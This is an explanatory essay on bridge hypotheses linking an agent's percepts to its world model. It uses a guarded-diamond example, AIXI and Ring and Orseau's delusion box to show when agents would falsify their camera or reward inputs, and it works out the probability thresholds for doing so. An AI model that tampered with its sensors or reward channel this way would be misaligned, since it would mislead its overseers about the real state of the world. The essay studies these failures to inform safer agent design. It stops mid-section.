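# How an agent's assumed link between percepts and world decides whether it protects its sensors or the world

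## What links an agent's percepts to its picture of the world?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in data about its surroundings through sensors and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Everything it concludes about the world therefore depends on an assumption about how sensor readings relate to the world. Researchers who study this assumption call it a bridge. It matters for AI safety because a machine told to protect an object may instead protect a picture of the object. This can happen if the bridge is false or if the machine's goal concerns only the readings.

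The usual illustration is a diamond in a vault. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with this example, using several cameras and a model that predicts what they will record. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out.) A single camera is enough here. Light bounces off the diamond and enters the camera, where a circuit checks the image and writes 1 into a memory cell if it finds a diamond shape and 0 if it doesn't. The agent reads the cell, becomes more or less confident that the diamond is in place, and acts, for example by leaving the door shut or sounding an alarm.

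The memory cell in this example is called a register. A percept is the data the agent receives at one step. Here it is a single 1 or 0, but in a richer machine it might be a whole camera frame or a reward number. The agent's world model is its set of hypotheses about what exists and how it changes, for instance that there is a diamond, which stays put unless somebody moves it. A bridge hypothesis is a belief about which physical states go with which percepts, such as "the register holds 1 exactly when a diamond sits in front of the camera". A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent picks the actions it expects to make that number high. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) computes utility from the agent's interaction history, which is the record of its actions and observations, but a designer could instead compute it from the states of the world model.

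That belief can be false in many ways. ARC imagines a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake that reflects light in the same way, and another who tampers with the sensors. A robber could also write a 1 straight into the register. In each case the percept stays the same but the diamond is gone. An agent that is satisfied in these cases has one of two defects. Its utility may depend only on the percept, so it has lost nothing it values, and its bridge may be accurate. Or its utility may depend on the diamond, and it wrongly believes that a 1 guarantees one. Both agents would behave the same way, but better evidence about cameras would help only the second.

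### Why some bridge is needed

Evidence counts for or against a hypothesis through prediction. A hypothesis gains credence when it gave a high probability to what the agent then received, and loses credence when it gave a low one. But a hypothesis about the physical world gives probabilities to arrangements of atoms. It contains no 1s and 0s, or reds and greens, so it makes no prediction about percepts until something translates. Write *w* for a hypothesis about the world, *b* for a bridge and *e* for a percept, and Bayes' rule reads:

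P(w, b | e) ∝ P(e | w, b) × P(w, b)

Strike out *b*, and the first factor on the right has no value.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, made the same point about real physics in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Quantum field theory is short and elegant, but it doesn't specify what you will see when you turn your head two degrees to the right. To predict its own observations, an agent needs the laws of physics plus rules for translating fields and particles into those observations, and she called the translation monstrous. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describe a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff".

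Rob Bensinger's toy agent Cai, from 2013, is a small example of the translation. Cai receives a stream of cyan, magenta and yellow, which so far runs CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY. It initially assumes that it is a black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid, that every tile is white, black or grey, and that fixed local laws change the tiles over time. Only the four tiles that share an edge with Cai can affect it directly, so it guesses that each group of four colours represents its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order.

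Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit all the percepts Cai has received. Under Hypothesis A, cyan always means black, yellow white and magenta grey. The laws of the grid must then be complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white and a grey turns black. A black tile between two whites turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. Hypothesis B has only one law, that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but its bridge is more complicated. The colour code is the same except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

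The two hypotheses diverge at the third group, CYCM, where the northern colour switches from yellow to cyan before switching back in the fourth. Under Hypothesis A, a black tile appeared to the north and then vanished, while under Hypothesis B, a grey tile passed through and Cai's senses misreported it. The colours so far are not enough to tell which hypothesis is right, but the two predict different tiles and colours from then on.

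So an agent can trade complexity in its physics against complexity in its bridge, and Bensinger warns about both extremes. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent can use them to justify any world. His example is a universe that consists of one apricot, each of whose atoms has its own link to some elaborate experience. If bridges must be extremely simple, the simplest hypothesis is a world whose objects are shaped just like the percepts, because the bridge can then be almost trivial. In the vault, this second mistake would produce an agent that believes its universe contains a 1 and no diamond. There is no agreed way to balance the two. The wiki entry *naturalized induction* (learning by an agent that treats itself as part of nature) lists finding reasonable prior probabilities for bridge hypotheses as an open subproblem.

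In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger doubts that an agent can do without bridges, though having none would be tidier. Percepts cause updates to hypotheses, so an agent with no link between the two would be like a Cai that collects its colours and throws them all away. The one possible exception he knows of is updateless decision theory, which has no updatable hypotheses, but he says he doesn't understand it well enough to judge. Demski and Garrabrant are less sure that a separate bridging hypothesis is the right structure, and remark that it is certainly not how they imagine babies learning.

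### Updatable and fixed bridges

A designer could instead build in a fixed bridge, a single rule linking percepts to the world with no uncertainty attached. Bensinger objects that the designers themselves are not infinitely confident about how a machine's percepts arise from physics, and that making the agent unable to doubt the rule does not make the rule true.

In an example with invented numbers, a guard agent starts with a 50% chance that the diamond is in the vault. It gives 90% to the bridge "the register holds 1 exactly when the diamond is there" and 10% to the bridge "the register is stuck at 1". It then reads a 1. The chance of that reading was 55%, made up of the 50% of cases with a diamond and the 5% with no diamond and a stuck register. The agent's confidence in the diamond rises to 50/55, or about 91%, and the probability it gives to a stuck register rises from 10% to about 18%.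 The agent then carries the diamond out of the vault with its own arm, and the register still holds 1. Only the second bridge allows that reading when the diamond is gone, so the agent drops the first bridge and stops treating the register as evidence about the diamond.

If the same agent has a fixed bridge, a rule linking percepts to the world that it can't revise, its confidence that there is a diamond in the vault goes to 100% at the first reading of 1. If it then carries the diamond out and reads another 1, it must conclude that there is still a diamond in the vault. It might decide that its arm failed, or that somebody brought a second diamond. Because it can't revise the bridge, it can revise any belief in its world model to fit the reading, however well supported that belief was. This can happen even if the agent cares about the diamond as much as we would want it to.

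### AIXI and the Cartesian agent

The best-known agent with a fixed bridge is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI interacting with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The reward may be rare, as in chess, where it can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time.

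AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Each candidate program takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI discards any program whose output contradicts what it has received. Each remaining program has a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI then calculates the weighted average of total reward over these programs for each possible plan, and takes the first step of the best one. This calculation is uncomputable, but AIXI is still used as a theoretical yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

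AIXI's world model is the collection of surviving programs. Hutter notes that any ontology, any view about what sorts of things exist, is implicit in them. One program might simulate a vault, a diamond, the light and the camera, and print what the register would hold. A shorter one might just print 1 for ever. If both match the history, AIXI keeps both. Its bridge is the rule that AIXI senses whatever the environment program prints. This rule still lets AIXI learn about changes in its camera. If the camera starts inverting its pictures, AIXI can model the change with a program that prints inverted pictures from some step onwards. The programs can represent any doubt an agent might have about its camera, but AIXI cannot doubt the last step, from printout to percept, or consider any other way for the environment to reach it. Its goal also extends no further than its percepts, because its utility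 is the reward it receives. Bensinger calls this kind of goal preference solipsism.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after René Descartes, who held that the mind could exist without the body. A Cartesian agent models its reasoning and percepts as separate from the physical world. It is often compared to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is computing the player. Demski and Garrabrant use the same comparison and add that AIXI is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environments. The environments are computable and AIXI is not, so none of the programs it considers can contain it.

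Kosoy gave Filan an example of how oddly a Cartesian agent can reason. Somebody throws a towel over its camera and every pixel goes black. A physicist would give essentially no credence to the idea that the laws of nature change whenever this particular camera goes dark, because nothing in physics singles out one camera. The agent gives this idea far more credence than it should, because "all my pixels are black" is a very short description in the language of percepts. A program that runs ordinary physics until that moment and then alters a constant is therefore only slightly longer than one that never alters it.

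People disagree about how much this would matter in practice. According to a commenter on Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with Hutter, Hutter thinks the agent would watch its own hand through its own camera and so build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its action bits. Bensinger replies that an agent could predict what a sensor will show without realising that its memories depend on what the sensor is pointing at. He argues that even with a scanner pointed at its own memory cells, AIXI would remain confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. He seems right about AIXI as Hutter defined it, since none of the hypotheses it considers allows for damage to its body corrupting its memories.

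In Kosoy's own proposal, the agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, in what she calls a bird's-eye view. The agent searches each hypothesized universe for places where its own source code is running, and the inputs the code receives there are the percepts that the hypothesis predicts. The bridge follows from the agent's knowledge of its own program, so nobody has to write it in by hand. Others have worked on AIXI directly. Wyeth and Hutter think most highly of reflective AIXI, a version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. Its main limitation, they write, is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

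## How can one goal refer to an object, a camera image or a register?

A designer who wants a machine to keep the diamond safe has to define that goal in terms of something the machine can compute. The goal could refer to the diamond, its image in the camera or the 1 in the register. Normally all three agree, so a goal about any of them will produce the same behaviour. The three goals can produce different behaviour once the machine can change one of these things without changing the others.

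An agent is input-directed if its utility depends on its percepts or rewards, and world-directed if its utility depends on the states of its world model. One model can supply both kinds of goal, though this is disputed. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argued that a Cartesian agent's hypotheses are all about its own internal states and their possible causes. Cyan, a practising statistician, replied that this is true only of the agent's predictions, which concern the registers that hold its sensor data. Cyan added that the hypotheses behind those predictions are programs that model whole universes, and that such a program can represent a world with no agent in it. Cyan is right, at least about the diamond, because a program that simulates the vault represents both a diamond and a register, and a utility function could depend on either one.

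### One vault, three plans

Suppose the machine must choose one of three plans for the night (the probabilities are invented). If it stands guard, the diamond will still be there in the morning with probability 0.9, and because the camera is working, the register will also read 1 with probability 0.9. If it tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves, the register will read 1 unless the tape slips, which gives a probability of 0.99, but the diamond will survive with probability 0.5. If it writes a 1 directly into the register and leaves, the register will certainly read 1, and the diamond will again survive with probability 0.5. Taping and writing are both tampering, which means changing a sensor, register or reward process so that it no longer reports what its designers built it to report.

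Three agents differ in what they value or believe. The register-keeper values a 1 in the register and has accurate beliefs about cameras. The informed guard values the diamond and shares those beliefs. The misled guard also values the diamond, but it has the fixed bridge "the register reads 1 exactly when the diamond is there". Each agent assigns utility 1 to success and 0 to failure, so a plan's expected utility is the probability the agent assigns to its success.

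| Agent | Guard | Photograph | Edit the register | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register-keeper | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | Edits |
| Informed guard | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Guards |
| Misled guard | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | Edits |

The misled guard correctly predicts that writing a 1 into the register cell will make it read 1. But its bridge then leads it to conclude that there must be a diamond in the vault, so it makes the edit and leaves the door unwatched, believing the diamond is completely safe. The register-keeper makes the same edit while knowing that the diamond has only an even chance of surviving the night.

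An agent that valued the camera image would choose the photograph. It would rate guarding at 0.9, the photograph at 0.99, and editing the register at 0.5, because the edit does not affect the image. Among agents with accurate beliefs, then, a goal about the diamond leads to guarding, a goal about the image leads to the photograph, and a goal about the register leads to the edit.

The register-keeper and the misled guard have identical rows in the table, and their rows would match with any other numbers too. The misled guard's fixed bridge ties the 1 exactly to the diamond, so under every plan the guard gives both the same probability. The two agents therefore rank all plans alike, and someone who only watched them act could not tell which was which.

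The misled guard and the register-keeper still need different repairs. An accurate bridge between its percepts and the world would turn the misled guard into the informed guard. The register-keeper already has an accurate bridge, so the designers would have to change what it values.

The commenter jimrandomh, also writing under *The Problem with AIXI*, thought it hopeless to fix a utility function over percepts by making it cleverer. In his view, a utility function limited to a sensory channel is either wrong or has "a second induction system hidden inside it". In the vault, the register-keeper's utility function could ignore any 1 that arrives just after something moved near the lens, but to tell good 1s from bad ones it would have to work out from the percepts whether there was a diamond, which the world model already does. Another commenter, matheist, asked how anyone could make a utility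 function correspond to the world when the agent has only perception immediately available. The informed guard is a partial answer. It also has only percepts, but it uses them as evidence about the diamond, which is what it cares about.

An agent whose goal is about its input can also fail because of a false bridge. Bensinger's earlier post *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes a hypothetical AI that examines its own transistors under a microscope. It finds that each one holds a positive or a negative voltage, but it still needs a hypothesis about which voltage represents a 1. With the wrong hypothesis, an agent that wants its register to hold a 1 would set it to 0. Machines have to discover such facts about themselves, as people did. The post gives the example of Aristotle, who thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood.

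### Evidence that moves only one of them

Suppose the designers loosen the misled guard's bridge, so that evidence can change it. They also seal the register, which leaves only guarding and the photograph to choose from. The guard now puts probability 0.1 on the bridge "the register follows whatever is in front of the lens" and 0.9 on its old rule. It rates the photograph like this:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941

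Guarding is worth 0.9 under either bridge. The guard will still choose to tape up the photograph unless its doubt about its old rule exceeds about 0.18.

That night the tape holds and the register reads 1. Both bridges gave this reading the same probability, so it tells the guard nothing about which is right. But there is also a scale under the diamond's stand, which errs 2% of the time, and the scale reports no diamond. Under the old rule a reading of 1 means that the diamond is there, so the report can only be an error, with probability 0.02. Under the other bridge the diamond had an even chance of going missing, and the report has probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the guard's credence in the bridge that follows the lens becomes:

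(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

The photograph's value falls to about 0.63. The next night, with a new diamond on the stand, the guard stands guard.

The register-keeper can read the same scale and draw the same conclusions about the lens and the missing diamond. But it still expects a 1 with probability 0.99 from the photograph and 0.9 from guarding, so it tapes up the photograph again. If the designers add the scale's reading to its utility function, it will have a second register to edit.

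The two agents would also differ before any evidence came in. Suppose somebody offers the misled guard, while its doubt is still at 0.1, a conclusive test of which bridge is right. The guard puts the chance that the test would confirm the old rule at 0.9, and it would then go ahead with the photograph, which is worth 0.99. If the test instead showed that the rule was wrong, it would stand guard, which is worth 0.9. The average is 0.981, against 0.941 without the test, so the guard would accept up to 0.04 of extra risk to the diamond to take the test. The register-keeper would give up nothing for the test, since the photograph is worth 0.99 to it whichever bridge is right.

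If somebody breaks the seal on the register and writes a 1 to it, however, the guard goes wrong again, because neither of its bridges allows for a 1 that didn't come from the camera. Under the old rule, a 1 means a diamond. Under the other, it means that something diamond-shaped is in front of the lens, which must be the diamond if no photograph is up. The guard would therefore rate the edit at 1 and attribute any contrary reading from the scale to a fault in the scale. More evidence wouldn't correct this, because evidence can only shift credence among the bridges that an agent is able to consider.

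How wide to make that set is a hard design question. In *Bridge Collapse*, the post that followed, Bensinger (2014) wanted an AI that takes everything, itself included, to be physical. In the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the AI should leave room for other views of what exists. Building in wave-particles would be a mistake if the world turned out to be made of strings, and the world might even be a simulation running inside a universe with quite different laws. Another commenter made the general point that evidence can correct a prior that is slightly too high but never a prior of zero.

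In the vault example, if the guard initially sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the register follows the lens, two nights of the same bad report from the scale raise that to about 38%, well past the point where it stops using the photograph. If the guard starts at zero, even a thousand nights of such reports would not raise the probability.

Bensinger accepted that an agent could in principle give a tiny weight to nearly any hypothesis. He suspected that in practice the designers would have to keep the range narrow, because people must be able to check a prior before they trust a machine with it, and strange hypotheses make it harder to check. The vault example shows the drawback of a short list, since the designers have to think of the photograph, the written register and everything else a thief might try.

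### Camera-hacking as a way to edit reality

Nobody would deliberately build a machine to think, as the misled guard does, that writing in a memory cell protects a diamond, but Bensinger worried that a Cartesian agent might arrive at something similar on its own. He pictures such an agent and its environment as two idealised computers, Alice and Everett, that can affect each other only by exchanging bits. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse*, he wrote that, of any values we gave her, Alice could care only about those that amount to patterns in her own sensory experience.

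A commenter, Adele_L, doubted this and asked why an agent couldn't try to make as many paperclips as possible according to its model of the world, if it could update that model from its senses and the model mostly predicted the effects of its outputs correctly. Bensinger mentioned that Alex Mennen had already designed a variant of AIXI with preferences over its environment, and he agreed that somebody could build a Cartesian agent that wants paperclips, not just the experience of them. But he thought it hard to predict how much progress that would be.

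His reason was that such an agent might tamper with its inputs, believing it was changing the world. Everett's memory contains whatever paperclips there are, as well as the hardware Alice runs on, including her camera. Alice might not recognise that editing the camera is a roundabout way of editing her own inputs. She might instead see it as "a godlike way of editing reality as a whole", and suppose that a small change to one part of Everett had created billions of paperclips. She would then be a misled guard who, unlike the register-keeper, had the goal her designers intended but failed at it completely.

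Bensinger said only that he couldn't rule this out. He didn't think he understood the mistakes Cartesian agents make well enough to anticipate them, and he gave this as a reason not to rely on such agents even as a stopgap. Whether Alice would make this mistake depends on where her bridge ends. If it runs straight from "I see a paperclip" to "there is a paperclip", she will make it. If her model of Everett includes a camera that obeys the same laws as everything else, she will infer from those laws that putting a picture in front of the lens changes what the camera records but not the number of paperclips.

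### What AIXI can learn from a magnifying glass

A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* called laofmoonster gave an example in which AIXI correctly distinguishes a change in its view from a change in the world. AIXI finds a magnifying glass and holds it near its camera. At the correct distance, everything except the glass appears upside down. AIXI experiments and finds that gravity has not flipped, it is still on the ground and the lights are still above it. It concludes that the glass is turning its view upside down and the world has not flipped. So an agent whose own bridge is fixed has learned something very like a bridge hypothesis.

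The commenter questioned what the talk of bridges adds. Reading glasses and retinas both filter incoming light, and an agent could believe in one such filter or in several. Nothing seems to determine which filters belong to the agent and which to the world.

If AIXI can learn how a magnifying glass changes its view, it should be able to learn just as easily what a photograph taped over the lens does. An agent with AIXI's hypotheses that valued the diamond in its model therefore need not be misled by the photograph, so a fixed bridge causes harm only when it ties percepts directly to the objects the agent cares about. AIXI itself values reward, and learning how its camera works also teaches it how to tamper with the camera. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them, isolates that problem.

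But the inference in the example relied on AIXI having other evidence. The glass flipped the image without affecting AIXI's contact with the ground, and AIXI could see the glass. In the vault, the scale provides this other evidence. Suppose that the camera and scale both report through a single register, and the agent has overwritten it. The agent now receives the same percepts whether the diamond is on its stand or gone, so it can distinguish the two cases only by its prior and what it learned earlier.

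Experiments with lenses won't teach AIXI to doubt its memory either. If an intruder changes last night's 0 to a 1 in the guard's log, a guard with suitable bridge hypotheses can give some credence to its memory being wrong. AIXI can only look for a world in which the register did read 1 last night.

The dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests how an agent could do better, and partly explains what a bridge adds. Bensinger considers how he would predict the effects of a hallucinogen. He can study other people, mice or simulated brains, and use the bridge hypotheses he accepts in his own case to infer what those brains experience. Because he thinks of himself as one mind among many, he can then predict what the drug would do to him. A vault guard that reasoned this way could watch an intruder rewrite the log of another guard of the same make, and begin to doubt its own log. AIXI could learn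 everything about the other machine and remain certain of its own history, since it doesn't count itself among the things it observes. A rough answer to the commenter's question is that a filter is inside the agent, in the sense that matters here, when changing it would alter how the agent stores its percepts or reasons from them.

### Gravity drowned

An agent can also go wrong by failing to distinguish different kinds of thing. Bensinger opens *Bridge Collapse* with TALE-SPIN, a 1976 program that made up stories by inferring how its characters would respond to problems. In one story, a thirsty ant named Henry walks to the river, where his friend Bill Bird is sitting on the bank. Henry slips and falls in, and the story ends with the words "Gravity drowned."

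The program's conclusion followed from its rules. Its programmers had represented falling as gravity moving a character, just as one character might pull or carry another. So when Henry fell from the bank into the river, the program inferred that gravity was in the river too. Bill, a friend close by, rescued Henry. The program had no information that gravity could swim or had friends, so it concluded that gravity drowned.

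The mistake is in the program's types, the basic kinds it sorts things into. TALE-SPIN put gravity in the same type as ants and birds. An agent that did this with percepts would treat the 1 in its register as another object in the vault, and might try to work out its weight or whether a thief could steal it. A more convenient vocabulary wouldn't remove the need to distinguish percepts from objects. A note in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* discusses describing Cai's grid in cyan, yellow and magenta, the colours Cai sees, instead of black, white and grey. Cai would still have to distinguish the cyan it perceives from the cyan it supposes a tile to have.

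AIXI makes the opposite mistake by strictly separating percepts from the world. Bensinger wants an agent that keeps the two types but connects them with many bridges, which it can test and revise. He says nobody has yet shown how to write such a program, or even formalised how its bridges should work.

One way to soften AIXI's separation of agent and environment is to let the same laws explain the agent's actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter examined a variant that does this, called joint AIXI, which puts actions and percepts into a single sequence and predicts it with one weighted mixture of programs. They proved that even in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the action before it, there is an infinite sequence of actions for which the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero. Under ordinary AIXI's mixture, that probability never drops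 below a fixed positive level.

Joint AIXI gives more weight to programs that predict the agent's actions well, so a program that gets the percepts right can still end up with too little weight because it predicts the actions poorly. In the vault, joint AIXI could reject a correct theory of the camera because the theory did not predict when the guard would make its rounds. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy for the original mixture, whose probabilities can add up to less than one. Rescaling them to add up to one lets joint AIXI learn any environment that involves no chance. They think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. Their negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

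Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture every problem that comes with being part of the world but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The diamond, the register and the guard would all be stretches of the same tape, and something would still have to specify which bits the guard's goal refers to.

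## Why would an agent that values its inputs falsify them?

The register-keeper in the vault edits its register because the numbers invented for that example make editing the best plan. Ring and Orseau made a more general argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They considered four idealised agents, variations on AIXI with different goals, and gave each a device for rewriting its own inputs. They concluded that three of the four would use it.

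### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world in two. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense, with the vault, the diamond and the camera in it. The delusion box lies between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation oₑ, and the agent receives

o = d(a, oₑ)

where a is the agent's action and d is the function that the box computes. The agent chooses d, because every action has two parts: a program for the box to run at that step, and an ordinary action such as moving an arm. At the start the box passes every observation through unchanged. If a thief takes the diamond and the camera's circuit sends a 0, the agent can have the box turn the 0 into a 1.

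The agent has to learn that its actions have two parts and that its environment contains a delusion box. It assigns some probability, P(DB), to the hypothesis that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their arguments need.

All four agents learn and plan as AIXI does, by weighing the computable environments that fit their history. They differ in what counts as utility and in how much the future matters to them.

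| Agent | Utility | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Equal, up to a fixed horizon |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal, up to a fixed horizon |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that fit its history h | Only one step counts, a fixed distance ahead |

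AIXI is the reward-seeker with a prior that favours short programs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments work for any prior, so their results don't depend on the preference for short programs. He also notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau acknowledged this by calling their results "statements" rather than theorems.

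### How sure the reward-seeker has to be

The reward-seeker can program the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Write p for P(DB), and r̄ for the average reward the agent expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box pays 1 per step if the box exists, so it is worth at least p. To find the most that honest work could be worth, Ring and Orseau suppose that the agent would earn a perfect 1 if there were no box. Honest work is then worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), and the agent will use the box once

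p > p × r̄ + (1 − p), which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will therefore use it by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it will use the box by the time it is 91% sure.

The agent may well start using the box sooner. If honest work earned the same r̄ whether or not there was a box, the agent would use the box as soon as p passed r̄, which is 50% in one case and 90% in the other. Because programming the box leaves the rest of the action free, the agent might also be able to try the box and do its job in the same step. A failed attempt would then lose no reward, so any nonzero chance that the box existed would be enough reason to try it.

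Raising the agent's reward only delays the tampering. An agent that expects 0.99 from honest work will still tamper once it is about 99% sure that the box works. The Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself, must prove that a change is an improvement before making it. The box is an improvement by the measure the agent was built with, so, as Ring and Orseau note, this requirement would not stop the agent from using it.

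*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a small example of an agent falsifying its inputs. The agent explores a maze of tiles, looking for one that dispenses reward. Another tile modifies the agent so that all its later percepts are maximally rewarding. The agent searches normally until that tile comes within the six steps it can plan ahead, then abandons the search and goes straight to it. Afterwards it has no reason to do anything useful, since every action brings the same reward. The agent must already be able to predict the tile's effect, so the demonstration illustrates the choice but doesn't show how an agent would discover such a tile for itself.

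### The goal-seeker and the predictor

Suppose the designers want a goal-seeking agent to bring the diamond back from a distant room, and they define success as a certain sequence of camera frames. The honest trip takes 20 steps, but the shortest sequence of frames that would satisfy the definition takes only 10. Since utility halves with each step, honest success is worth 2⁻²⁰, and a film of 10 frames is worth 2⁻¹⁰ if there is a box to show it. The agent will use the box once

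p × 2⁻¹⁰ > 2⁻²⁰, which rearranges to p > 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

So a one-in-a-thousand chance that the box exists is enough for the agent to use it. In general, the threshold is 2^(film length − honest route length), with both lengths counted in steps. The threshold is this low because the agent is very impatient. If utility fell by only 1% per step, the agent would need to be about 90% sure the box existed before using it to save the same ten steps. If the film were as long as the honest route, the agent would gain nothing by using the box.

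This agent knows the diamond is still in the distant room. Its designers meant the frames as evidence that the diamond had come back, but they wrote the frames themselves into the goal. A better bridge hypothesis would therefore not make the agent want to fetch the diamond.

The prediction-seeker uses the box to make its inputs easy to predict. Each wrong prediction discards at least half the weight of the environments still in play, so an agent needs about n errors to settle on a hypothesis with a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If all the environments with a box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰, and the one true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent becomes convinced that there is a box after about 20 errors but would need about 1,000 to work out exactly what lies behind it. Once convinced, it can have the box show the same frame for ever and never make another mistake, without knowing what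 lies behind the box.

### Why the knowledge-seeker refrains

The knowledge-seeker wants its history to rule out as many environments as possible. Suppose it programs the box to show a long string of complicated digits. The agent could have worked out the digits in advance, and every environment with a box would produce the same ones, so the string rules out none of those environments. However the agent programs the box, the total weight of the surviving environments can't fall below the combined weight of those with a box.

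An unaltered camera frame can rule out more environments than one produced by the agent's own program. It might rule out every environment in which a thief came last night, for instance, and further frames can bring the total weight of the remaining environments down towards that of the true one. The agent gives this up whenever it replaces the camera's input with its program's output. So Ring and Orseau conclude that it "will not consistently use the delusion box". Their argument is about a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave much the same.

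So an input-directed agent, whose utility is computed entirely from its history, can still have a reason to leave its inputs alone. But the argument depends on the box running an ordinary program whose output the agent can predict. If the box could pass on noise from a truly random source, each random bit would surprise the agent and rule out about half of the remaining weight. In simulations by Aslanides, two agents that valued surprising percepts became fixated on noise and stopped exploring. A third explored normally because it valued how far each percept shifted its beliefs about its environment, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and noise doesn't shift those beliefs. Ring and Orseau describe their agent as maximising the entropy, or unpredictability, of its inputs, which makes it more like the first two.

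They suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. This seems too quick, even leaving the noise aside. Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a way to stop agents with all sorts of goals from deluding themselves. A knowledge-seeker in the vault would want to see clearly whether somebody had stolen the diamond, but would have no particular reason to stop the theft.

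### Yudkowsky's and Dewey's versions

Other people made similar arguments about reward. A 2013 entry on the forum LessWrong credits an earlier version to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in a January 2005 message to the SL4 mailing list that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do through that channel. Ring and Orseau went further by working out how sure of the box an agent would have to be to use it, and by arguing that the problem extends to agents that receive no reward.

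Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to reward maximisers on the same grounds as Yudkowsky. He argued that they would alter their environment to get reward whether or not this achieved what their designers wanted. A reward is a number that arrives from outside, and the agent prefers any future in which the number is high. The observation-utility maximiser, his alternative, does without it. Its designers give it a function U that scores whole histories of actions and observations, and it picks the action with the highest expected score:

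sum over possible histories h of P(h | action) × U(h)

This agent would have no use for a register of reward numbers, because U doesn't depend on them. It would also have no reason to replace U with something easier to satisfy, since it would judge the replacement by its current U.

But scoring histories inside the agent is not enough. The goal-seeker in the delusion-box argument also has its own utility function and receives no reward, yet it uses the box because its function depends only on observations. U can depend on actions too. It could assign 0 to any history in which the agent reprogrammed the box or taped a photograph over the lens, and score the remaining histories by what the camera showed. This would work for every kind of tampering the designers thought to include. If they missed one, such as paying a thief to tape up the photograph, the agent could still use it.

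Dewey also proposed value learning, in which the agent gradually learns which outcomes people want without relying on reward. Hibbard proposes solving the delusion box problem by computing utility from a learned model of the environment, which would make the agent's goals concern the world rather than its inputs.

### The register that predicts reward best

Bensinger's example from 2014 explains how an agent could end up with the equivalent of a delusion box, even though nobody would deliberately install one in a real machine. His agent is AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run because it considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Suppose its only sense is a camera that faces outwards. It could still learn that the camera has a computer behind it by seeing its shadow or reflection, ramming a wall and studying the dent, or finding a filing cabinet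 full of AIXI specifications.

Eventually the agent learns about the hardware that delivers its reward. A sensor picks up the reward signal and passes it to a circuit, which stores it in a register. Usually the sensor and the register agree, so both predict the agent's reward equally well. But suppose a loose wire makes them differ on five steps out of a thousand. On those steps, the agent receives the reward in the register. Any program that predicts reward from the sensor's reading gets the first of these steps wrong, so the agent discards it and keeps the programs that predict reward from the register.

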